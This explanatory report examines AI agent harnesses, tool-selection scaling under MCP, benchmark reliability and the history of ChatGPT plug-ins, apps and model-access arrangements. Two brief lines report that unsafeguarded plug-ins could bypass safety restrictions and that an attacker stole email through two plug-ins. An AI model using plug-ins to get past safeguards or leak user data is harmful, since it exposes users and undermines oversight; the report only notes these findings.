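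The 28-point gap on GAIA comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 56% of the harder questions in a simple loop of reasoning and action and 84% in a harness with separate roles for planning, acting and checking. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a software fault at Anthropic. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also used a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, while the other harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools.

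### Whether stronger models need less help

Starace expected more capable models to depend less on the harness, as the narrowing spread of scores on SWE-bench Verified might also suggest. This held on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness, after excluding failed runs, was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, gained the most from a better harness.

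Both patterns make sense. A strong model can answer an easy question in almost any harness. On a hard question, a weak model may fail even with a good harness, while a strong one can make use of it. If so, models would stop needing their harnesses on old tasks but still benefit from them on new ones. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one family of models and the comparison includes the change of tools. GPT-5.5, also a strong model, had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions.

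### Ranking models and ranking systems

If models gain unequally from a harness, changing the harness can change which model ranks first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 led in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the intermediate one and GLM-5.1 in the fullest one. The experiment used only 100 tasks, each run twice, so some of those leads are too small to trust, but the harness can change rankings in larger experiments too.

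Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They measured how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness) and models on their own. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994, and rankings of models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

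More tasks would hardly improve the rankings of models. For a benchmark with *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT / t + V_MH / h + V_E / (t · h))

V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models. V_MT and V_MH measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task and on the harness, and V_E is the remaining variation. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by *t* approach zero, but V_MH / *h* remains. If V_M and V_MH are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 0.67. With ten harnesses, the limit would be 0.91.

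In the leaderboard's data, adding even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues still find a clear difference between the two kinds of ranking, and that difference applies to the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. A score in the Provider Adapter describes a system that a customer could use. The Standard harness tests a simpler system, and its scores support conclusions about the model alone only to the extent that the ranking would hold in other harnesses.

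### Memory, interfaces and outside tools

A core model's score therefore depends on its harness as well as its weights. This gives some support to the modular view, because software outside the model can make a system more capable. Such software can even make a system more general in Chollet's sense, since Astra, running in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels.

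But most of these harnesses changed what the model could remember, how it planned and checked its work, and when it stopped, without adding a new source of knowledge or skill. Wang and colleagues tested such features one at a time in a harness of their own. On hospital websites, Qwen3.6 completed 44% of tasks when the harness summarised old turns and about 5% when it didn't. Without summaries, it usually failed because the history outgrew the space allowed. Removing an explicit plan lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same tasks from 18% to almost zero but made no difference to Qwen's. The model wrote the summaries and plans itself, so these features relied on abilities it already had.

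The evidence is mixed where the tools did vary. In the programming study, the simplest harness offered only a command line, and the other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The stronger models gained almost nothing from these tools, probably because they could already do this from the command line. The better search tool may have contributed much of the 28-point gap on GAIA, but the experiment can't confirm it. Neither study tested whether plug-ins from outside companies make a system better at unfamiliar tasks. To test that, researchers would need to keep the harness fixed, add and remove the plug-ins, and use tasks that the plug-ins' makers had not prepared for.

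The results are more relevant to whether outside companies can build good harnesses. Private reasoning belongs to the model's developer. ARC Prize can pass Astra's private reasoning back to the model but can't read it, and an outside company can do this only as long as OpenAI offers the feature. Companies can use summaries and visible notes without such permission, and in Lencevicius's four games these were enough for Gemini to score 63 points, compared with 72 for the Provider Adapter.

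## What happens as the number of tools grows

A plug-in that helps with one kind of task can make a system slightly worse at the others, because the model has more to read and more to choose from. Suppose a new plug-in raises the success rate by *g* percentage points on the share *s* of tasks that need it, and lowers it by *c* points on the rest. The average change is

s · g − (1 − s) · c

A plug-in for booking ferries might add 80 points on the one task in 200 that involves a ferry, which would raise the average score by 0.4 points. If its presence lowers the score on every other task by half a point, the system does worse on average with the plug-in. A large collection of plug-ins therefore improves the average only if each one lowers scores on unrelated tasks by very little.

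### Descriptions and results fill the context

A thousand tools with descriptions of 200 tokens each take up 200,000 tokens before any work starts. That would fill the entire context window in one worked example from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Real descriptions can be much longer. Anthropic describes another setup in which 58 tools from five services take about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000 of those tokens.

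The harness also sends the descriptions again each time it runs the model. At the $10 per million input tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 200,000 tokens of descriptions cost $2 per run. A task with 20 tool calls and 21 runs would cost $42 for the descriptions alone. Discounts for recently processed text reduce the bill, but they don't free any space in the context window.

Tool results also take up space in the model's context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who wants the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting copied from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript as the result of one tool call and writes it out again in the next, which can add 50,000 tokens and may introduce copying errors.

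### Similar tools are easy to confuse

Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A model that confuses those two could send a private message to a whole department.

In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), models operate a computer through both its screen and MCP tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.9 when the harness first retrieved the relevant tools, and 18.0 without that step. Shuffling the tools made almost no difference, so their order probably did not cause the lower score.

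A description can also leave out how to use a tool, for example by requiring a due date without specifying whether to write "6 November" or "2024-11-06". In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. But the samples make the descriptions longer, which uses more of the context.

### Errors over a chain of calls

If a task needs *n* calls to succeed and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*^*n*, assuming that errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. At 98% reliability per call, a 20-call task succeeds about 67% of the time and a 50-call task about 36%.

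Checking and retrying improve these odds considerably. Suppose a check catches a share *d* of failed calls, and the model tries each of those once more with the same chance of success. The reliability of each step becomes

p + (1 − p) · d · p

| Share of failures caught | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 36% |
| 50% | 81% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |
| All | 99% | 98% |

Unnoticed errors soon become the main limit, since nothing prompts a retry when, for example, the model has moved the wrong meeting. Some calls are also unsafe to repeat. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay the bill twice.

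Real errors aren't independent. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models three times on each of 108 long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 38.6% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 77% of the tasks at least once and 6% all three times. It actually solved 51.9% at least once and 20.4% all three times. The model tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so trying again helped less than it would have if attempts were independent.

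The number of steps did not explain the failures well. When Li, Zhao and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by average number of turns, the longest tasks were about as hard as the middle group, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored higher on the longest tasks than on the middle group. The researchers suspect that models often stop before they have looked at enough of the available information. They also found no significant link between how often a model's calls produced errors and its overall performance, perhaps because error messages help models correct themselves.

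### Showing the model fewer tools

Context use and confusion depend mainly on how many tools the model is given at once, rather than on how many the user has installed. A harness can keep a large collection and give the model a small part of it.

In Anthropic's version of tool search, the developer marks most tools as deferred. The context then starts with a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the model uses constantly. When the model needs another tool, such as one for proposing changes on GitHub, it writes a query. The search compares the query with the tools' names and descriptions. The full descriptions of the matching tools, typically three to five, then enter the context, and the model calls one of them in the usual way.

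With more than 50 tools, letting the model search for tools instead of showing it all of them reduced context use from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, though its figures work out at 89%. In its internal tests with large collections of tools, search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but search removed a similar share of each model's failures (49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5). If the tests are representative, showing a model every tool uses much more context and causes many more errors, and a harness can avoid much of both.

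When a model has to search for tools, it may miss one with a vague description, or it may not search at all if it has no indication that a suitable tool exists.

Skill packages, which load in stages, save space in a similar way. Suppose each package's name and short description take 50 tokens and its full instructions take 3,000. A harness with 100 packages starts with 5,000 tokens instead of 300,000, and adds 3,000 when a task needs one. The starting token count still grows with the number of packages. With 10,000 packages it would reach 500,000, so the harness would need a search step for packages too.

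Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for tools, in which each tool's description is a file in a folder. The model lists the folder and opens only the files it needs.

### Calling tools through code

Loading fewer descriptions doesn't help with long results. For those, the model can write a program that calls the tools and processes what they return. Anthropic's example is a manager who wants to know which of 20 engineers exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context, and the model adds them up in text. With code, the procedure is:

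1. The harness presents each tool to the model as a function that a program can call.
2. The model writes a program that fetches the team, their expenses and the budget limits, then compares the totals.
3. A sandbox runs the program and pauses it whenever it needs a result from a tool.
4. The harness passes each result to the program instead of the model.
5. The model receives only what the program prints, in this case two or three names.

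On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on GAIA, the set of research questions that Starace used, rose from 46.5% to 51.2%. *Code execution with MCP* reports a larger drop, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this comes from a single worked example with no measure of accuracy.

Code also changes how errors accumulate. The model writes the rule for adding up a person's expenses once, and the program applies it to all 20 people. But if the program counts refunds as spending, its totals will be wrong for everyone who had a refund, and the model won't see the individual items that might have revealed the mistake. The developer also has to provide a secure sandbox and monitor what runs in it.

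These methods have since spread. *Advanced tool use*, an unofficial guide, lists Anthropic's features as generally available, along with one that uses code to filter web results and reduces input tokens by about 24%. In September 2026, OpenAI added an experimental Codex feature that extends search to the model's own history. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text for details the notes left out.

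### Benchmarks with real tool servers

Several benchmarks test models on real MCP servers. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with earlier ones, including MCP-Universe and *LiveMCPBench* (2025). *The Tool Decathlon* introduces the Toolathlon benchmark.

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | How it checks success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs check the answer, with live data where needed |
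| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | A language model judges the attempt |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | A script checks the final state of the files and applications |
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | A language model compares the answer with a list of facts |

In one task from the Toolathlon benchmark, the model has to find students' homework in an email inbox, run each program, and enter a mark of 10 or 0 in the course software, using only the latest version if a student submitted twice. Models see about 70 tools per task on average. The best success rate in October 2025 was 38.6%, by Sonnet 4.5. Between about 15% and 35% of attempts, depending on the model, included a tool result too long for the harness to show in full, and most models did worse in those attempts.

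MCP-Atlas gives the model 6 to 37 tools per task, and the model needs 2 to 8 of them. The requests never name a tool, and nearly all require at least two servers. In the paper, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1%. The top score on the public leaderboard, Scale AI's *MCP Atlas*, rose from 62.3% in an earlier version to 83.6% in a later one. Better models explain only part of that rise, because in April 2026 Scale AI also changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include neither MCP-Atlas nor Toolathlon, so these scores may understate what the newest models can do.

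Bandi and colleagues used an automated diagnosis to sort about 6,900 failures by cause. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 9.0%, and all tool-call problems combined accounted for 36.7%. In the other 63.3%, the model misunderstood the request, stopped too early, or drew the wrong conclusion from what the tools returned.

Models with similar scores failed for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 78.2% of the 1,000 tasks, stopped too early in about 93 of them, compared with about 8 for Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 combined its evidence wrongly in about 52 tasks, compared with about 16 for Gemini. OpenAI's o3 Pro, a strong reasoning model, passed only 44.5% and called no tools in 40% of its failures.

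This suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the core model's judgement. It doesn't show that choosing tools is a solved problem, because no task offers more than 37 tools, and a user with many plug-ins could have hundreds.

The number of tools in a public catalogue also overstates how many are ready to use. *LiveMCPBench* started with 5,588 server configurations and kept 70, mainly because most of the others needed private access keys or accounts with other services. *Toolathlon* found bugs or missing functions in many open-source servers and had to repair them or write its own.

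### Which tools people install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public MCP tools on 19,388 servers, which developers had published by February 2026. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used a language model to separate narrow tools, such as one that transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as those that browse the web, control a computer or run code.

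General-purpose tools made up 14.3% of the tools but received 45.4% of downloads. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over 16 months. Downloads were also concentrated by subject and maker. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work received 90% of downloads. Official servers from companies such as Google and Stripe supplied about 5% of the tools but received 58% of downloads.

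Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they record installations, not tool calls. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The count leaves out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chat products, so it overrepresents use by programmers. It also treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Human reviewers agreed with the model's classification of tools as narrow or general only 72% of the time.

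The count may also miss some of the most heavily used general tools, because coding assistants often have file editing and a command line built in. One command-line tool gives a model access to every program on the computer. Software developer Simon Willison writes in his note on *Code execution with MCP* (2025) that he no longer uses MCP with coding assistants because command-line programs and code libraries do the same jobs more effectively.

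These findings weaken the claim that breadth comes from many specialised plug-ins. A few general tools can support a wide range of work if the core model knows how to use them, whereas many specialised tools overlap. Stein matched the tools to a US government list of 18,796 work tasks and found at least one tool for only 2,060 of them. Many of the remaining tasks are physical, and matching at this level of detail is unreliable, but the result still shows that the number of tools is a poor measure of the range of work they cover.

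Specialised tools still account for more than half of downloads, however, and a general tool often needs the same permission as a specialised one. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's password, or through code with an access key, but the user has to grant access in each case. A hospital's connection to its own medication records might appear in the figures as a single download, or not at all, but no browser or code interpreter could replace it without the hospital's consent.

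## Ways of opening a model to third parties, and how each has fared

A hospital can decide whether an assistant may read its medication records, but only if the assistant's developer allows the connection. The developer also decides whether another company may build its own medical product on the same model. Some developers allow neither, while others publish the model's weights for anyone to use.

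### Six degrees of openness

The table lists six common arrangements, roughly from most closed to most open. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send text to the model and receive its output, while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the developer invites them in | Everything |
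| The developer's own products only | Use the assistant as the developer built it | Any account or feature |
| Access through an API | Put the model into their own products, with their own harness and tools | A customer's access, a model version or a feature |
| Reviewed plug-in directory | Offer tools and instructions inside the developer's assistant | A plug-in's listing and its access to the assistant |
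| Open protocol | Write a tool that any compatible assistant can use | Its own assistant's support for the protocol or for a particular tool |
| Published weights | Run, study and retrain the model, and attach anything to it | Future versions, but not the copies people already have |

Third parties can bring their tools into an assistant or bring the model into their own products. A bicycle shop in Leeds, for example, could publish a plug-in that lets ChatGPT look up its stock, or it could pay for API access and put an assistant on its own website. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the harness and decides which plug-ins to recommend. On its own website, the shop does both and can leave out its competitors.

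The three approaches also differ in what the shop loses if OpenAI withdraws access. Without the plug-in, the shop has one fewer way to reach customers, but its stock service still works with other assistants. Without the API, the assistant on its website stops working until the shop connects another model. If the shop runs a model with published weights, nobody can switch off its copy, but it has to pay for the computers.

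A developer can sell API access to its model but allow no outside plug-ins in its own assistant, or the reverse. MCP only standardises how tools connect to an application that already has a model, so it doesn't give anyone access to one.

Disconnecting a plug-in doesn't undo actions already taken through it. OpenAI warns, for instance, that disconnecting the plug-in for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, does not cancel a trade the user has already submitted. A plug-in's maker may also keep data received before the user disconnected the plug-in.

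Of these arrangements, the API has grown strongly. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Willison noted the company's figures for API traffic, which rose thirtyfold, from 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 to 6 billion in 2025. Part of that increase may come from newer models, which write more tokens per request when they reason at length, so the number of customers may not have grown as fast.

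Published weights have been especially useful for research. Lin and Xu could train Qwen3-8B with a code interpreter, and Lenton and colleagues could compare changed weights with stored programs, because the models' developer had released the weights.

### Safe Superintelligence and building alone

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest case of a company that builds without third parties. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 to develop a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. He said at the time that SSI would not build products before reaching that goal, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* Other companies therefore have no product to attach a plug-in to.

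Safe Superintelligence's *Superintelligence is within reach* gives two reasons for this plan. With a single goal, the company can avoid the distraction of management overhead and product cycles. Its business model is supposed to protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

The first reason is plausible. A company with a public assistant has to answer support requests, review plug-ins and keep old features working for its partners, which takes people away from research. The second reason depends on patient investors, because a company without revenue needs their money.

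So far SSI has found that money. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion in total funding, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. SSI is an extreme example of a wider trend. The Economist counted 29 new AI research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial.

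In August 2026, however, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an estimate that some SSI investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days. Sutskever did not comment, and SSI still promised only "one goal and one product" on its website when Singh wrote about the company in October.

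Sutskever qualified the plan in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan" (quoted by Marketing AI Institute). He also expected SSI's model to learn from deployment, which would require people to use it before it was finished. This doesn't necessarily contradict the original plan, because a company can release its main system in stages without first selling lesser ones. The July 2026 announcement of Nvidia's investment still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory (NVIDIA, 2026).

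Outsiders have little evidence on whether the plan is working. According to the announcement, Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, and Nvidia's newest systems will give SSI about ten times as much computing power. But Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and Globes expects it to recover its investment through SSI's purchases, so its decision to invest is not an independent test of the research.

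### OpenAI's first plug-ins

In *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023), OpenAI announced that it would open ChatGPT to outside companies through plug-ins, releasing them gradually to study their use, their impact and any safety problems. It began with a small number of developers and paying subscribers from a waiting list.

Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Wolfram, made the first ChatGPT plug-ins. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a code interpreter. It also published the code for a third tool, which developers could run on their own servers to let ChatGPT search their documents.

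A plug-in's maker had to write a manifest, a short file that told ChatGPT what the plug-in did and where to find it. For the bicycle shop, it might have looked like this, without the logo and contact details:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "v1",
  "name_for_human": "Bike Stock",
  "name_for_model": "bike_stock",
  "description_for_human": "See which bikes we have today.",
  "description_for_model": "Look up current stock by bicycle, size and branch.",
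  "api": {"url": "/openapi.json"},
  "auth": {"type": "none"}
}
```

The shop also needed a web service that could report its stock, and a second file listing the requests the service accepted. That file used OpenAPI, a general standard for describing web services that is unrelated to OpenAI. At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plug-ins to turn on. ChatGPT put their documentation into the context, and the model could then call them much as it called the calendar tools in the errand with Dana.

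OpenAI was cautious about the release partly because its testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI also limited its own tools. The browser could read web pages but not submit forms, and programs in the code interpreter had no internet access. An action such as ordering groceries therefore had to go through another company's plug-in.

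On 8 June 2023, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced the feature, Willison (2023) reported in *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that plug-ins did not yet have product-market fit. That is, they had not shown that enough people wanted them in that form. The remark came from a blog post that its publisher had since withdrawn, so the evidence for it is second-hand.

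OpenAI closed the plug-ins the following spring. Users could not start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and they stopped working altogether on 9 April, according to Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*

### From custom GPTs to the plug-in directory

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and reference files, and sometimes a connection to an outside service. People could make one without programming. A user typically opened a GPT made for one purpose, such as checking a contract, instead of choosing a set of tools for a general conversation.

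OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside services again in October 2025 with apps, which it described in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). Apps connect through MCP and can show interactive interfaces inside the conversation. Users can call an app by name, and ChatGPT can suggest one when it seems useful. Willison, who was in the audience when Altman introduced apps, noticed that Altman mentioned GPTs and MCP as earlier steps but not the 2023 plug-ins.

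Two months later, developers could submit apps to a public directory. According to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025), a submission includes MCP connection details, testing instructions and the countries where the app should be available. Developers must provide a privacy policy and may request only the information their app needs.

Approval did not guarantee customers or income. OpenAI was testing ways to recommend apps based on the conversation, past use and the user's preferences, so it influenced which approved apps people found. Developers could send users to their own website or app to complete a purchase, but only for physical goods. OpenAI said it was exploring other ways to charge, including for digital goods.

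Meanwhile, OpenAI was building a separate collection of plug-ins for Codex, its coding assistant. The collection began in March 2026 with 20 integrations, including Slack, GitHub and Google Drive, according to the software company Alpic. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026) records that developers could distribute their approved apps as Codex plug-ins from that month. In July OpenAI merged the two collections into one plug-in directory.

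The directory differs from the 2023 version in several ways. ChatGPT now uses installed plug-ins automatically when they seem relevant, although users can still select one by name. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose whether an app asks for permission every time, before any change, or only before important changes. Some plug-ins can also start a task in response to an event, such as a colleague editing a document.

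OpenAI has also added extensions, which let a plug-in change ChatGPT's user interface. An extension can open a full-screen app from the ChatGPT sidebar, edit supported files, or let the user mention a particular item in a prompt. The bicycle shop could use an extension to let a customer browse its catalogue and then ask ChatGPT to compare two of the bicycles.

Several parties can now block a plug-in. OpenAI's developer guidelines set minimum standards that a plug-in must meet to stay in the directory. An employer can disable it for the whole workforce or for certain roles. The user can disconnect it, and the outside service decides what the user's account may do. OpenAI also gives some plug-ins a "Verified" badge after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness, but it warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security and privacy review.

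A company can also keep its plug-ins out of the public directory. Plug-ins that employees make are private at first, and employees with permission can share theirs with colleagues. Administrators can import a whole catalogue from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A business can therefore have its own directory inside ChatGPT, but it still depends on OpenAI's product.

The new plug-ins are replacing custom GPTs. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating new GPTs, except in workspaces under FedRAMP, a US government security programme. Existing GPTs keep working until their retirement date, according to OpenAI's *Catatan rilis* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its release notes. Customers may be able to move a GPT's instructions and reference files into a plug-in, after which the original GPT becomes read-only.

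| Format | Introduced | How a user starts it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plug-ins | March 2023 | Turns them on at the start of a conversation | Closed in April 2024 |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023 | Opens a GPT made for the purpose | No new ones for affected Enterprise customers since October 2026 |
| Apps | October 2025 | Names the app or accepts a suggestion | Part of the plug-in directory since July 2026 |
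| Current plug-ins | March 2026 in Codex, July 2026 in ChatGPT | ChatGPT selects an installed plug-in, or the user names it | In use |

### Why the first plug-ins failed

The models of 2023 may have been too weak to use plug-ins reliably. If each call worked 90% of the time, a task that needed five calls would succeed only about 59% of the time, and people would soon go back to using shops' own websites.

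But weak models were probably not the only problem with third-party plug-ins. Willison had not kept using any of them, although ChatGPT worked well enough for him with OpenAI's own browsing and code interpreter modes that he used those every day. He is a programmer and only one user, but his habits match Stein's later finding that general-purpose tools receive a disproportionate share of downloads.

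Another explanation is the interface. Willison quotes the developer Matt Rickard, who argued that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. People who don't know find it hard to steer the model through chat alone. Having to choose plug-ins at the start made this worse, because users often discover halfway through a conversation that a tool would help. OpenAI's later designs address both complaints with interactive views inside the conversation and automatic selection of plug-ins, which suggests that OpenAI also saw the interface as a problem.

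Rickard's argument is also partly about demand. If someone only wants a table at a restaurant they already know, even an ideal chat interface saves little time. Half of the twelve original partners were in shopping, travel or restaurant bookings, where good websites already existed. The early Codex integrations mostly connected to work services. Preparing for a meeting can involve a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents, and no single website combines them all. Demand may therefore have been low for the particular plug-ins offered in 2023, rather than for plug-ins in general.

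Developers also had limited reason to invest. In 2023 they wrote a manifest for one assistant and could reach only the users OpenAI had admitted. Today one MCP server can work with several assistants, so each improvement reaches more people. Early security problems may also have discouraged some users. By May 2023, a researcher had shown that an attacker could steal email through two plug-ins.

We can't fully separate these causes by looking at later growth, because models, interfaces and the choice of plug-ins all improved between 2023 and 2026. ChatGPT's audience also grew, from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures Willison noted. The evidence is strongest for the interface and the choice of services, but better models probably made automatic selection practical, because a model that often chose the wrong plug-in would have annoyed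 users more than a menu did.

### MCP under a foundation

When OpenAI announced its first plug-ins, it predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and said it was working on an early version of one. The standard its directory now uses came from Anthropic, a competitor.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Block contributed Goose, its open-source assistant, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding assistants.

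MCP's maintainers still make decisions under the same rules as before the transfer, but competitors now have less reason to fear that Anthropic will steer later versions towards its own products. Anthropic could not have taken back the versions that others were already using, because MCP was open source. Large AI companies still have influence through the foundation, so the standard is not independent of them, though it may be neutral between them.

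Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers at the time of the transfer, and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to work with MCP. ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor had adopted MCP. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use here, as in Stein's data.

Tool-call counts reflect actual use more closely. By August 2026, ChatGPT users were making 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The number nearly doubled each month on average and more than doubled in August, which accounted for over half of the total increase.

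The foundation, which promotes MCP, reports only that users made 98 times as many calls in August as in January, without giving the total for either month. January was also a low starting point because OpenAI had planned to begin rolling out the first approved apps to users around then. Call counts also don't measure how many people used the tools or how many tasks were completed. One request for help with a meeting can produce calls to four services, and a model that makes mistakes may call the same tool repeatedly.

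Changes in ChatGPT probably contributed more to the sudden rise in August than better models did. OpenAI had merged its directories in July and was giving users more ways to find and use connected tools. The foundation also credits MCP's removal of sessions in July, which lets a service send each request to any free machine. That would help services handle more calls, but it doesn't explain why users made more of them.

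Other companies also reported large increases. Monthly MCP calls at the email service Resend doubled between July and August and soon passed a million. At Railway, which runs software for other companies, daily MCP users grew more than sixfold over the same period. Many of these users were launching software and checking logs, which looks like routine work rather than experimentation. But the foundation chose these examples for an article that also advertised its conference, so they may not be typical.

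### Anthropic's and Google's directories

Claude's directory had just over 75 connectors in December 2025, all of which used MCP. If each connector corresponds to one server, the directory contained less than 1% of the public servers that Anthropic counted at the time. An open protocol lets anyone publish a tool, but most people will probably see only the few that their assistant's developer lists. MCP's maintainers run a public registry of servers that is separate from any one assistant.

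Google has adopted MCP in Gemini, but it already owned many of the services that people want an assistant to use. In September 2023, it connected Bard, as Gemini was then called, to Gmail, Drive, Maps and YouTube. Google can supply both the model and the tool for a task such as moving a meeting in Google Calendar, while OpenAI and Anthropic need Google's permission to reach the calendar.

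## Competition between model developers and the companies that build on them

Google benefits when ChatGPT can access Google Calendar because the calendar becomes more useful, but Google may also lose some Gemini users to ChatGPT. A model developer faces a similar tradeoff when another company builds a product on its model. The product brings the developer business but may compete with the developer's own assistant.

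### Why a platform owner gains from complements

A complement is a product that makes another product more valuable, as film does for a camera. Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, explain why even a monopolist normally wants good complements for its platform. If an outside company makes a better coding assistant, programmers will pay more to use it, and the underlying model's developer can collect part of the gain through the price it charges for access. The developer should therefore make its own assistant only if it can do so better or more cheaply than outside companies.

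Farrell and Weiser also list exceptions. A platform owner that can't charge freely for access may try to earn its profit on the complement instead. An owner may also fear that the complement's maker will become a rival platform, or it may misjudge its own interests.

Kevin Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, distinguishes granting access to a platform from giving up control of it. He studied 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004. Giving independent hardware makers more access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times. Where owners also gave up some control of the operating system, the additional effect was positive but about a tenth as large.

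Handheld computers are a loose analogy for language models, but the result suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit of outside innovation while keeping control of its core model. That control creates a risk for outside companies, because the developer can withdraw their access.

### A rival that pays $16 for access

Suppose a model developer sells a coding product for $20 a month. Serving the model costs $8 per customer and everything else costs $4, so the developer earns $8. A rival wants to sell a similar product using the same model, and the developer charges it $16 per customer for access.

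| Per customer | Developer's own product | Rival's product |
|---|---|---|
| Developer receives | $20 | $16 |
| Cost of serving the model | $8 | $8 |
| Developer's other costs | $4 | $0 |
| Developer's profit | $8 | $8 |

The developer earns the same from selling access to a rival as from selling its own product when the access price equals its retail price minus the other costs it avoids, here $20 − $4 = $16. A rival that also has other costs of $4 would break even at a retail price of $20. A rival that can do the same work for $3 would make $1 at that price, and one with a better product may attract customers who would never have bought the developer's.

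In this example, the developer would therefore lose money by excluding the rival unless all of the rival's customers switched to the developer's product. If the rival has 100 customers and 60 of them switch, the developer's monthly profit from these customers falls from $800 to $480, so the developer would need another motive to exclude the rival.

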